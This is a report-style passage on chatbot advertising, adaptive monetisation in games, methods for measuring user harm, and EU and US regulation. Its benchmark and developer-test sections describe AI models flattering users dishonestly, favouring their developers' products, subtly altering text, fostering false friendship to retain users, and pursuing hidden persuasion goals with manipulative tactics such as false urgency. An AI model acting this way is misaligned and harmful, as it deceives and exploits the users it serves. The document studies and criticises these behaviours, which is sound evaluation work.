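### Advertising and shopping inside chatbots

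Advertising now gives companies more reason to try to use conversational AI to persuade people to spend more or stay longer. OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By October it had more than 100,000 advertisers and offered ads in 83 countries, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), OpenAI reported that advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August.

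ChatGPT's advertising revenue was running at $3 billion a year after Cyber Monday on 30 November, up from $2 billion before the holiday season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so this is at most about $3 per user per year, and a rate based on a shopping peak may not last. It is also unclear how well the advertisements work. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) noted that advertising agencies had recently said they were not seeing results.

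The advertisements depend on what people tell the chatbot. Osmundson (2026) explains in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a language model infers what a user wants from several turns of conversation, and the system then runs an auction among advertisers. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) reports that Google uses both the question and the generated answer to choose advertisements for its AI search summaries, and that Microsoft uses signals from the conversation.

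Advertising gives a company reasons to improve its chatbot as well as reasons to exploit users. A model that identifies what someone needs can give better advice and choose a more relevant advertisement. But *Monetizing Intelligence* points out that a better free service gives subscribers less reason to pay to avoid advertisements.

Many people already use chatbots to shop. Salvi and colleagues cite estimates that 30% to 45% of US consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and that about 23% made a purchase with its help in December 2025. Amazon and Walmart have developed their own shopping assistants. A retailer earns money directly from what its assistant sells, so it has a particularly strong reason to favour products with higher profit margins.

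OpenAI has denied optimising ChatGPT for time spent and has promised that advertising will not affect its answers. If it keeps that promise, ChatGPT should influence what people buy much less than the persuading chatbots in the book experiment did. But the chatbot that only listed sponsored books first and the one that persuaded most people to choose them looked identical to shoppers. They differed only in the instructions given to the model, which users of a commercial chatbot normally cannot see.

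## How can one tell whether an adaptive system harms its users?

Users often fail to notice when software is steering them, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that a system is harmless. Time and money spent, the figures companies watch most closely, are not much more informative. A player may spend an extra €50 because a game has improved or because it has become harder to resist, and the sales figures would be the same in both cases.

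### Why more use can mean less benefit

Companies usually infer people's wants from their behaviour. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away.

In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and a session is a stream of items such as videos. After each item, the impulsive self wants another with probability p, and the user then continues without thinking. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to leave. Only the reflective self's benefit counts as the user's welfare.

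Each item is worth v on average to the reflective self, which has a probability q of staying interested after each one. Watching an item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. This gives two formulas:

expected items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the items the reflective self wanted, and the second covers the items the user watched only because the impulsive self kept going.

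Suppose q is 0.9, so the reflective self wants ten items on average, and v is 1.5 and W is 1. Each item brings a net benefit of 0.5, so the ten bring 5 in total. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content harder to resist but no better.

| Chance that the impulsive self wants another item (p) | Average items per session | Average benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 5 |
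| 50% | 11 | 4 |
| 75% | 13 | 2 |
| 80% | 14 | 1 |
| 83.3% | 15 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

The platform can observe only the middle column, which looks like steady success until the user quits. If the platform had made its content interesting for longer, so that the reflective self wanted 14 items and the impulsive self played no part, the benefit would have been 7. A session of 14 items can therefore be worth either 7 or 1 to the user, and the platform cannot tell which from the session's length.

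Content that is harder to resist can also be better. If v in this example rises with p, from 1.5 to 1.5 + p, the user's benefit climbs from 5 to a peak of about 9.7 at 12 items per session. Engagement keeps rising until about 24 items, where the benefit has fallen to zero. The platform would therefore be right to increase engagement only up to 12 items per session.

The model optimistically assumes that users can predict how much they will overuse a service, so they never keep using one that makes them worse off on average. Someone who always expects to watch for ten minutes but stays for an hour might keep using such a service for years, and the company would not get the warning that a sudden departure provides. The model also covers time rather than money, though an impulsive user can buy gems as easily as start another video.

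### What to measure instead

A company could ask people a few weeks after a purchase whether they would make it again, and count their refund requests. But people may defend a choice to avoid feeling foolish, and the number of refund requests depends on how easy they are to make, so a low number may mean only that customers have given up. The UK government's research found five mobile games with no way to ask for a refund within the game, and Epic locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges.

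Spending relative to income is a more direct measure of financial harm, but game companies rarely know their players' incomes. As in the loot box surveys, players' own estimates are rough, and a small purchase can look extreme for someone with almost no spare income. Bank records would be more accurate, but only some people would agree to share them.

Failed attempts to stop are a sign that people are acting against their own wishes. Software can record when someone deletes a game and reinstalls it, raises a spending limit they set themselves, or cancels a subscription and soon restarts it. Some of these people have just bought a new phone or changed their minds. This measure also does not count people who have a serious problem but have never tried to stop.

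Lost sleep can reveal harm to players who spend no money. A company can see that someone was playing at three in the morning, but not whether that person works nights or was awake with a baby. Its game records also don't show that a player who closed the game at midnight stayed up watching videos until three. Wearable devices measure sleep better, though the people who own them may not be typical.

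Screening questionnaires for gambling or gaming problems allow comparisons with other research, but their scores change slowly. The PGSI covers the past 12 months, so a score at the end of a two-month test mostly reflects the period before the test. It also misses people who overspend on direct purchases but never gamble. Questionnaires on gaming disorder focus more on loss of control over play than on spending.

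Combining several measures makes sense, but researchers should choose the main ones before they see any results. A harmless system that went through 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

### Comparing an adaptive system with a fixed one

Even accurate measurements of a problem don't show what caused it, because heavy spenders may already have been in debt or sleeping badly. Researchers can find out whether an adaptive system is the cause by randomly assigning some users to it and others to a fixed version, then comparing the two groups months later. In large groups, random assignment evens out differences in income, impulsiveness and other factors, including those nobody measured.

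Almost any adaptive system would seem less harmful than a fixed version that showed everyone the company's most aggressive offer. A fairer comparison might use the terms that the company offered before it introduced the adaptive system.

Games companies already know how to run such tests. *Experimentation in Gaming* (Runge, 2025) describes experiments with difficulty, matchmaking, rewards and personalised offers. But teams that release a new event every week have at most a week to measure its effect, which is too short for most debts or gambling problems to develop. A few very large purchases can also distort average spending, so it may help to count the people who cross a threshold, such as spending more than a tenth of their disposable income.

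A common rule of thumb gives the number of users needed in each group:

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²

Here p is the average of the two groups' rates of problem spending, and δ is the difference between them. With this many users, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. If the adaptive system raises problem spending from 2.0% to 2.5% of all users, the calculation is:

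16 × 0.0225 × 0.9775 / 0.005² ≈ 14,000 users per group

Now suppose that all the problem spending is among the tenth of users most at risk. The same harm then raises their rate from 20% to 25%, and a test of these users alone needs far fewer people:

16 × 0.225 × 0.775 / 0.05² ≈ 1,100 users per group

The company would still have to screen about 11,000 people to find 1,100 at-risk users for each group. It would then have fewer people to follow, so it could spend its money on studying 1,100 people thoroughly, with interviews or bank records, instead of sending a brief survey to 14,000.

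The reduction in sample size also depends on correctly identifying who is at risk. If only half of the people the company labels "at risk" really are, the rate in the labelled group rises from 10% to 12.5%, and the test needs about 2,600 people per group. Researchers must also use information collected before the test to decide who is at risk. If they used spending during the test, the adaptive system could change who counted as at risk, and the groups would no longer be comparable.

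An evaluation should report results for at-risk users alongside results for all users, because an average can hide harm. If 90% of players become one point more satisfied on a 100-point scale and the other 10% become eight points less satisfied, average satisfaction still rises by 0.1 points.

A small test that finds no significant harm offers little reassurance. With 1,000 ordinary users per group and a problem-spending rate of 2%, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.2 percentage points. Even if the test found no difference between the groups, the system could still be raising the rate of problem spending by more than half.

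Multiplayer games are also harder to study because players influence each other. If a player with the adaptive shop shows off a new outfit, friends with the fixed shop may want one too, which makes the difference between the two versions look smaller than it is. Researchers can assign whole groups of friends to the same version, but they then need more players.

### The ethics of testing for harm

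A test can detect harm only if some of the people in it are harmed. In the at-risk example, the adaptive system would cause about 56 extra cases of problem spending among its 1,100 users. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers cannot justify causing real harm in experiments on people, and they used small, low-risk decisions instead.

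That objection is strong when researchers invent a harmful treatment, but much weaker when a company already uses the system on everyone, because the test then takes the system away from some people and exposes nobody new. Without a test, the same system would cause about 5,000 extra cases in a service with a million users, a tenth of them at risk, and nobody would know. If the company has not yet released the system, a test limits the first exposure to a small group.

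The test would still need safeguards. People outside the company should be able to stop it once harm passes an agreed level. Researchers who discover that a participant is in serious trouble should offer help, whichever version of the system that person has. Excluding vulnerable people from the test would protect them only until the company released the system to everyone.

Asking for consent can bias a study of overspending, because people who learn what it is about may spend more carefully and make the system look safer than it is. Giving both groups the same explanation keeps the comparison fair, though it may shrink the difference between them. Companies often run revenue tests with no consent beyond their general terms of service. A test for harm can use the same random assignment. Its main additional intrusion is collecting sensitive information about income, sleep or gambling, which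 is a good reason to ask people first and to keep their answers away from the system that chooses their offers.

### What outsiders can discover

Outside researchers usually cannot assign a company's customers to different versions of a system, but they can create test accounts. One account might buy something every evening, another might never pay, and a third might return after each losing streak. If the accounts receive different offers, that is evidence that the system responds to behaviour. Researchers also need several accounts that behave identically, because offers can differ by chance or because the company is running its own experiment.

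Test accounts show how a system treats users but not what happens to those users afterwards. The accounts also lack the long purchase histories that the system may rely on. A company may detect and block them, and using them to imitate a heavy spender costs real money.

Real users can fill some of these gaps by donating their data. In the EU, people have a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and they can also record their screens. Researchers can combine these records with users' answers to questions about debt or regret. The records could also expose a company that secretly gave each player different loot box odds.

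Users must volunteer to donate their data, and those in the worst trouble may be the least willing to do so. The donated data may also omit offers that users saw but ignored, or the company's predictions about them. Without random assignment, researchers still cannot tell whether the system caused overspending or reacted to it.

The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, goes further by letting officially vetted researchers request internal data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The researchers must use the data to study risks such as serious harm to mental health. This could give them records for millions of people instead of a few hundred volunteers. The most valuable records would come from the company's own randomised tests, which might show effects on heavy spenders that the company never looked for.

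This route does not cover smaller services, and a game that only sells its own items may not count as a platform. Companies can object that a request would reveal trade secrets. Even complete records contain only what the company chose to collect, which rarely includes users' income or regrets.

### Benchmarks for dark patterns in chatbots

Chatbots are easier to test from outside because they respond to anyone who writes to them. For *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) sent 660 prompts to 14 language models and used three of those models to judge all the replies. The prompts covered six types of behaviour, including favouring the developer's own products, flattering users dishonestly, and "sneaking" (changing a text's meaning while summarising or rephrasing it).

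On average, 48% of the replies contained the dark pattern that the prompt was meant to bring out. The rate ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. The rate was 13% for dishonest flattery and 77% for "user retention", which here means trying to create a sense of friendship, especially in ways that misrepresent what a chatbot is.

The researchers wrote the prompts to provoke bad behaviour, so these figures do not mean that half of ordinary replies are manipulative. The user retention score does not measure whether anyone stayed longer, and a warm reply to a lonely person could count against a model even if it did that person good. The test also used single replies from models without the private instructions companies add to their products, so it could not show how a companion app would respond to a goodbye.

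*DarkBench+*, by Liu, Jing and colleagues, extended the test to 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English and nearly 40 newer models. The average rate was about 28% in Chinese and 29% in English. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rates, at 18% in Chinese and 12% in English, and Gemma 3 27B had the highest, at 37% and 44%. The lower average does not prove that models improved, because the prompts, categories and judges had all changed. User retention remained very common, at 72% and 75%.

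Both benchmarks give every model the same prompts regardless of the user, so they would probably miss the chatbot from the earlier simulation that learned to encourage harmful behaviour in only 2% of users. To find such targeting, a tester would have to vary the user's background and history while keeping the request the same, much as an auditor does with test accounts.

### Developers' own tests of manipulation

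Some developers now publish tests of how well their models manipulate people, but the methods vary widely. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) uses a word game called MakeMeSay. The model has 15 turns to get another AI model to say a secret word without using the word, and it loses if the other model guesses the word. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games, compared with 13% for Grok 4.

xAI describes the game as a particularly simple test and concludes from the poor score that the model does not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion. The score is weak support for that conclusion. Tricking a small model into saying a word has little in common with convincing a person to buy something, and the political experiments found that chatbots persuade people largely by supplying a lot of information.

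Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which the model runs an influence campaign. A version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second-tier threshold for harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the test had become so easy that it no longer distinguished between strong models, and the targets were simulated.

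The Google DeepMind study, by Akbulut and colleagues, involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Two groups talked with Gemini 3 Pro about public policy, investments or health supplements. For one group, the model had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to favour a riskier fund, and was instructed not to deceive. For the other, it was also instructed to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. A third group read cards that argued for one side.

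In the investment task, people divided an imaginary $1,000 between two funds, then chose whether to keep a bonus of about $1 or invest it in the same way. Both groups that talked with the model were more likely than the card readers to reverse their preference and to invest the bonus. The instructions to manipulate did not significantly change either result. In the health task, the model had much less influence, and for some people it was less effective than the cards.

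The researchers also counted manipulative tactics in the conversations about policy. The model used them in 30.3% of replies when it had instructions to do so and in 8.8% when it had only the goal. Using more tactics did not reliably increase its influence. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to do so where it disparaged other groups. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt or fear when someone was already resisting.

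This is a serious problem for any benchmark that only counts manipulative sentences. A chatbot could improve its score by dropping clumsy tactics that put people off, while still influencing them just as much. Counting these sentences is still worthwhile, because trying to deceive people is wrong even when it fails, but it cannot replace measuring what people do.

The study covered only one conversation per person and small sums of money, and it did not test personalised manipulation of vulnerable people. Results from India differed from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so findings from one country may not apply in another.

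Most of these tests are designed to detect dangers far larger than overspending. Google DeepMind (2026) has a provisional threshold for models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in ways that cause severe harm. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would agree to argue for things like radicalisation. GPT and Claude models almost never did, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly every request. A model could pass all of these tests and still be very good at persuading people to buy in-game items they cannot afford.

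### Simulated users and real ones

Developers often use language models to play the user because testing with real people is slow and expensive. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on 165 customer service tasks. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 for how closely it matched human behaviour and ratings, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

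The simulated users were too cooperative. They gave all the necessary information at once, seldom objected when the assistant made a mistake, and rated the service more favourably than real people did. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

Neither study tested manipulation, but the same faults could distort a test of it. A simulated user who never gets annoyed might give in too easily, and would not show the anger that some people felt when a companion app tried to stop them leaving. In the Google DeepMind study, Gemini used manipulative tactics more often with simulated users than with real ones, probably because the two groups behaved differently. None of these studies checked whether a simulator can imitate a person with a gambling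 problem, which a test of overspending would require.

### Rare harms in real conversations

Some developers also test for emotional dependence, which is closer to the harm that an engagement objective might cause. In October 2025, OpenAI introduced a test in which language models grade whether ChatGPT's replies encourage unhealthy attachment. A month later, OpenAI added the test to the safety review before each release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model did better than its predecessor on a version of the test for users under 18. The test uses deliberately difficult cases, and OpenAI warns that the scores do not show how often such problems occur in normal use.

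Finding out how often harms occur requires records of real conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of a mental health emergency involving psychosis or mania, which would be 700,000 people out of a billion weekly users. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused any of these emergencies, since some people will have one in any week whatever software they use.

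A randomised test could show whether a change to the chatbot makes such emergencies more common. By the same rule of thumb, detecting a rise of a quarter, from 0.07% to 0.0875%, would take about 410,000 users in each group. An outside researcher could not recruit that many people, but each group would be less than 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

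## Which laws reach systems that adapt to each user?

A regulator can do little with evidence that an adaptive system harms its users unless a law covers the system. Lawmakers have written few rules specifically for these systems, and most existing rules address one aspect of them: the data they use, their objective, the interface people see, or the prices people pay and the harm they suffer. A company can comply with a rule about one aspect and still cause harm through another.

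### EU law already in force

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The article also bans systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour, again only if significant harm is likely. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

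Both bans cover systems that distort behaviour, whether or not they were built to do so. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which do not bind the courts, explain that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it to. This happened to the chatbots in the simulation by Williams and colleagues. One of the guidelines' examples, which is close to a loot box, is a game that analyses children's behaviour and gives them personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play.

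The need to show significant harm limits both bans. Under the guidelines, harm can be financial or psychological and can build up over time. A single €4 purchase would not count, but hundreds by someone behind on the rent might. A regulator would also have to show that the system was responsible for the harm, which is difficult without the company's records. The law firm Goodwin (2025) concludes that chatbots have minimal obligations under the Act unless they use explicitly manipulative practices.

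The Act also covers only AI, and its preamble excludes software that simply follows rules written by people. It therefore probably would not cover the puzzle game that made levels easier by a fixed rule, even though the change increased spending.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online platforms such as social networks. Its Article 25 bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, but the ban leaves out practices that EU consumer law or data protection law already covers (*The Digital Fairness Act*, EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026). According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, platforms must also be transparent about their recommender systems, and they may not show someone advertisements based on profiling if they are aware "with reasonable certainty" that the person is a minor. Profiling means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person from their data.

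The largest platforms must also offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling, and must assess and reduce serious risks, including risks to mental wellbeing. The Commission has used the DSA against addictive design. In 2024 TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw from the EU a scheme that gave users points for watching videos.

In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design broke the Digital Services Act. It objected to endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations, and thought users could dismiss the app's screen-time tools too easily. A preliminary finding is a formal accusation that the company can answer, so it does not establish a breach. It still matters for adaptive systems because the Commission objected to the recommendations themselves as well as to the features around them.

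### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices that predates in-app purchases and the attention economy. As a regulation, it would apply directly in all 27 member states instead of through 27 national laws. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, enforcement is the more important reason for choosing a regulation, because the Commission can itself enforce only rules that apply directly. In the largest cross-border cases, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

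The European Parliament and the member states can still change the proposal. Its rules would apply 12 months after it becomes law, which is a short time to redesign interfaces across the consumer internet, according to the blog. The whole act should be binding by 2030 at the latest, according to the introduction to a set of expert comments by Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) in *Digitalregeln*.

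Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording resembles the DSA's, but the ban would apply to every trader with an online interface. A company offering a single-player game or a subscription chatbot could not avoid the ban by arguing that its product is not a platform.

The proposal would also blacklist ten dark patterns, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, welcomes the list because regulators have struggled to prove case by case that such designs are unfair.

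The Commission could extend the list without a new law. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) support this power in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, but want it to cover the act's whole blacklist, including non-digital practices.

They also point out that the draft treats continuing to use a service as a decision that consumer law protects. A company could therefore break the law by manipulating someone into staying, even if they buy nothing. A companion app that pleads with users each time they say goodbye might be covered, since the pleading is meant to reverse their decision to leave. It is less clear whether a regulator could object to a promise of "one more thing", which kept people longest in the farewell experiment.

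Some adaptive techniques have little to do with what people normally call an interface. Matchmaking software can give a player who is about to quit an easy win by choosing weaker opponents, while showing everyone the same screens. A regulator would have to persuade a court that choosing opponents is part of operating the interface.

### Loot boxes and virtual currencies in the proposal

The draft calls loot boxes "paid-for variable reward systems", a term that also covers prize wheels and card packs. Adults could still buy them. But games would have to publish the odds for each type of item and let players switch the whole system off, according to Petrov (2026) in *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games*.

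Companies could not sell loot boxes, pay-to-win items or paid ways past artificial difficulty barriers in games directed at minors. In other games, they could not sell these things to a player if they knew with reasonable certainty that the player was under 18.

These rules do not depend on whether a prize has a cash value, and they would apply alongside gambling law. Tupikova (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act Covers Gambling, European Lotteries Object* that the proposal does not exclude gambling and that the lottery industry wants lawmakers to add an exclusion.

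Publishing odds by item type would still leave room for personalisation. A box might have a published 1% chance of containing a top-class hero, while software decides which hero each player gets. The software could keep supplying heroes from sets that a player has almost completed, to encourage more purchases, and the published odds would still be accurate. The general ban on manipulation might cover this practice, but someone would have to discover it first.

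Article 14 would require companies to show the real-money value of anything they price in a paid virtual currency. Petrov explains that if there is no direct value, the company must work it out without bulk bonuses or promotions. Suppose a game normally sells 500 gems for €5 but offers one player 800 gems for the same price. An outfit that costs 400 gems would be labelled €4 for everyone, although it costs the player with the offer only €2.50. The label would make spending easier to understand but would not show that players had paid different prices for their gems.

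In products for minors, paid currency would be off until a parent approved it. Petrov notes that the draft does not make clear how a game with both adult and teenage players should handle purchases needed to progress, or whether a child could still spend currency bought before the ban.

Two trade bodies, Video Games Europe and the European Games Developer Federation, called the proposal "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate" in a joint statement (Mobilegamer.biz, 2026). They said it would leave players with fewer games and undermine protections that already work, such as age ratings, parental controls and spending tools. The UK audits give little support to the claim that existing protections work well.

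The industry's concern about age ratings is more convincing. The draft would let authorities use ratings as evidence of a game's audience, and the trade bodies expect that every game rated below PEGI 18 would then count as aimed at children. PEGI now rates games with paid random items at least 16, so Petrov infers that a publisher would need an 18 rating to keep selling loot boxes in the EU. But a rating would be only one kind of evidence, alongside marketing and account data, so regulators could decide that a game rated 16 is meant for adults.

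The German games association also objects that the draft treats 6-year-olds and 17-year-olds alike. The HoYoverse settlement set its age threshold at 16, which shows that regulators can reasonably choose a different age.

### Systems that never infer age or vulnerability

Article 13 of the proposal would ban personalised prices based on profiling if they are "reasonably likely to cause harm" and the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Article 12 would ban traders from using profiling to advertise to people they know to be minors, and from using profiling based on sensitive data, such as health information, to advertise to anyone. Neither article would require a company to process more personal data to find out who is a minor or vulnerable.

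The earlier example of two offers shows how much this leaves out. The software never checked for signs of vulnerability, yet half of the players who saw offer B could not afford what they spent. In a game with 100,000 players, 10,000 would see offer B, and 5,000 of them would spend more than they could afford.

Each of those 10,000 players has a 50% chance of being in financial trouble, which is far from reasonable certainty. Yet the company could be almost sure that thousands of them were in trouble. A rule that depends on what a company knows about each individual can therefore fail even when the company knows that it is harming a large group.

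The rule could also discourage companies from finding out which players are vulnerable. If the company screened these players and identified the vulnerable ones with 95% accuracy, it would have to stop setting harmful prices for them, which in the example cost a third of the revenue. A company that never screened anyone would keep that revenue and could say it had not known. Article 29 would ban conduct that undermines compliance with the new digital rules, but it would be hard to use against a company for not collecting data that the act exempts it from collecting.

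It is also unclear what would count as a harmful price. If a shop sends discounts only to people who would not otherwise buy, a compulsive buyer pays the ordinary price every time, because the software predicts that they will buy without a discount. The shop can argue that an ordinary price harms nobody, even though this buyer pays more than most customers because they cannot resist buying. Article 13 would not apply if the shop kept prices the same and personalised only which items it showed and when.

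Article 10 might fill some of these gaps because it does not require the company to know that anyone is vulnerable. A regulator could argue that the system as a whole materially distorts people's economic behaviour. To show this, the regulator would probably need to compare the system with a fixed version of the shop, which only the company can easily do.

The bans on loot boxes and pay-to-win items apply to games directed at minors whether or not the company knows any player's age.

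The draft's definition of vulnerability covers age, disability, credulity and any "specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair a consumer's judgment. Sibony and colleagues welcome this as recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal is more critical, arguing that money worries, exhaustion, distress or loneliness can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure, and that companies observe people's behaviour and adapt to such weaknesses. Someone who overspends after a bad day at work might be vulnerable in her sense but not meet the draft's test.

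### Whether to restrict the data

Some critics would prefer to restrict the data that makes this possible. EDRi's *Breaking the extractive digital business model* (2026) treats data collection and behavioural profiling as the source of companies' power over users. In *Eine verpasste Chance*, a commentary on the German news site netzpolitik.org, Dachwitz (2026) calls the proposal a missed opportunity because it leaves consumers unprotected from online tracking and data trading.

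BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, had recommended in *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025) that companies switch off personalised offers by default, and that the EU restrict personalised pricing and ban paid loot boxes and premium currencies. The Commission adopted parts of this for minors and vulnerable people but did not restrict most personalisation for adults. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a wider ban on advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not contain it.

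CIPL (2026), a privacy think tank, argues against new data rules because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already covers personal data. It would prefer lawmakers to define harmful practices more precisely. Precise definitions would help with visible designs such as fake countdowns, but they are harder to write for a system that learns a new combination of offer, price and timing for every user.

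Restricting outside data would also do little to stop a game from learning from its own players, because the software in the example needs only their responses to earlier offers. Switching off personalised offers by default would have a much more direct effect, since most people would then see the same shop.

### Off switches for addictive features

Article 17 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, including autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions. Companies would have to let adults turn these features off, and the Commission could add to the list. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) write in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and the KIDS Act, a separate child-safety proposal, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

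Domínguez de Olazábal objects that the features would still be on unless users acted. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn them off by default for everyone but rejected this, partly because it might disrupt business models and the user experience. Among respondents to its consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted these features to be off until users turned them on. That figure excludes respondents who opposed any action, so it does not show what Europeans in general want.

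She compares the likely result to cookie banners, which became so irritating that people blamed the law rather than the tracking. She also wants the act to make clear that offering an off switch does not excuse a design that would otherwise count as manipulation.

The social media experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests that many people want such controls, though fewer would probably find them in a menu. Turning off streaks or autoplay would also leave the software's objective unchanged. If a player turned off streaks, software designed to increase days of use could learn to bring the player back with better-timed rewards.

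ITIF (2026), an American think tank, objects to the whole category, arguing that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that no clinical evidence shows that these features cause addiction, and that books and television can also lead to "excessive" use. The experiment found that people used social media more than they wanted to, which is a reasonable ground for giving them more control whether or not doctors call it addiction. But the experiment did not measure the effects of individual features, so ITIF has a point about those.

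CERRE, a Brussels think tank, warns in *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026) that very intrusive rules could drive vulnerable users to less safe, unregulated services. An off switch seems unlikely to push them there, since anyone who likes a feature can keep it. The risk is greater with a ban like Belgium's, which some companies obeyed and many ignored.

The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the proposed measures could prevent €13.7 billion in consumer losses each year, including the value of wasted time. That is about €30 per person in the EU. Any such estimate depends heavily on how many people use the new controls and how one values their time.

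### AI companions and shopping agents

The Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains that AI companions open to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". This duty would also apply to general chatbots that meet the proposal's definition. It concerns a chatbot's behaviour over time as well as the harmfulness of any single reply.

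Roeingh asks where engagement ends and dependency begins, and how a company could test for harm that may emerge only over time. Benchmarks that grade single replies would not answer these questions, because a chatbot whose every message was kind and honest could pass them and still gradually take up most of a lonely teenager's evenings.

Articles 26 and 27 of the Digital Fairness Act would also regulate AI agents that buy things for consumers. Busch, a professor of European business law, says these rules are meant to keep consumers in control of automated purchases, and that neither the DSA nor the AI Act covers such agents (Busch and colleagues). Control over the final purchase would protect people from an agent that spends without permission, but it would do less for someone who approves a €400 flight because the agent never mentioned one for €200.

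### Pricing and chatbot rules in the United States

The United States has no federal law that covers adaptive systems in general, so the rules vary by state. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect in November 2025, after a federal judge dismissed a challenge by retailers who said it violated their freedom of speech. Under the act, a company that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price must disclose this beside the price. The law exempts some businesses and prices, including certain subscription discounts. The penalty is up to $1,000 per violation.

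Customers learn from the notice that an algorithm used their data, but not which data or whether other people pay less. A customer who sees it can compare prices elsewhere, but a player can buy a game's gems only from the game or its authorised sellers. If every shop displays the same notice, people may also stop reading it. The law does not limit what a company can charge, and a company could still choose which items to show each player without personalising the prices.

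In July 2024 the FTC ordered eight companies that supply pricing services or advice to provide information about personalised pricing, which it calls surveillance pricing. Its staff reported in January 2025 that such companies could use details like a shopper's location, browsing history and mouse movements to set individual prices, and that they had at least 250 clients. Because the staff used hypothetical examples to protect confidential records, the study shows what these tools can do but not how much more any group of shoppers paid.

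In September 2025 the FTC began a similar study of companion chatbots. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.ai's owner, to explain how they earn money from engagement and how they test for harm to children. The FTC can use these orders to get information that outside researchers cannot, but a study does not itself create rules.

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, regulates companion chatbots directly. As introduced, the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging greater engagement. Lawmakers removed that clause before the governor signed the bill in October 2025.

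The final law requires operators to tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. For users they know to be minors, they must give a reminder at least every three hours to take a break, and must take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. People injured by a violation can sue.

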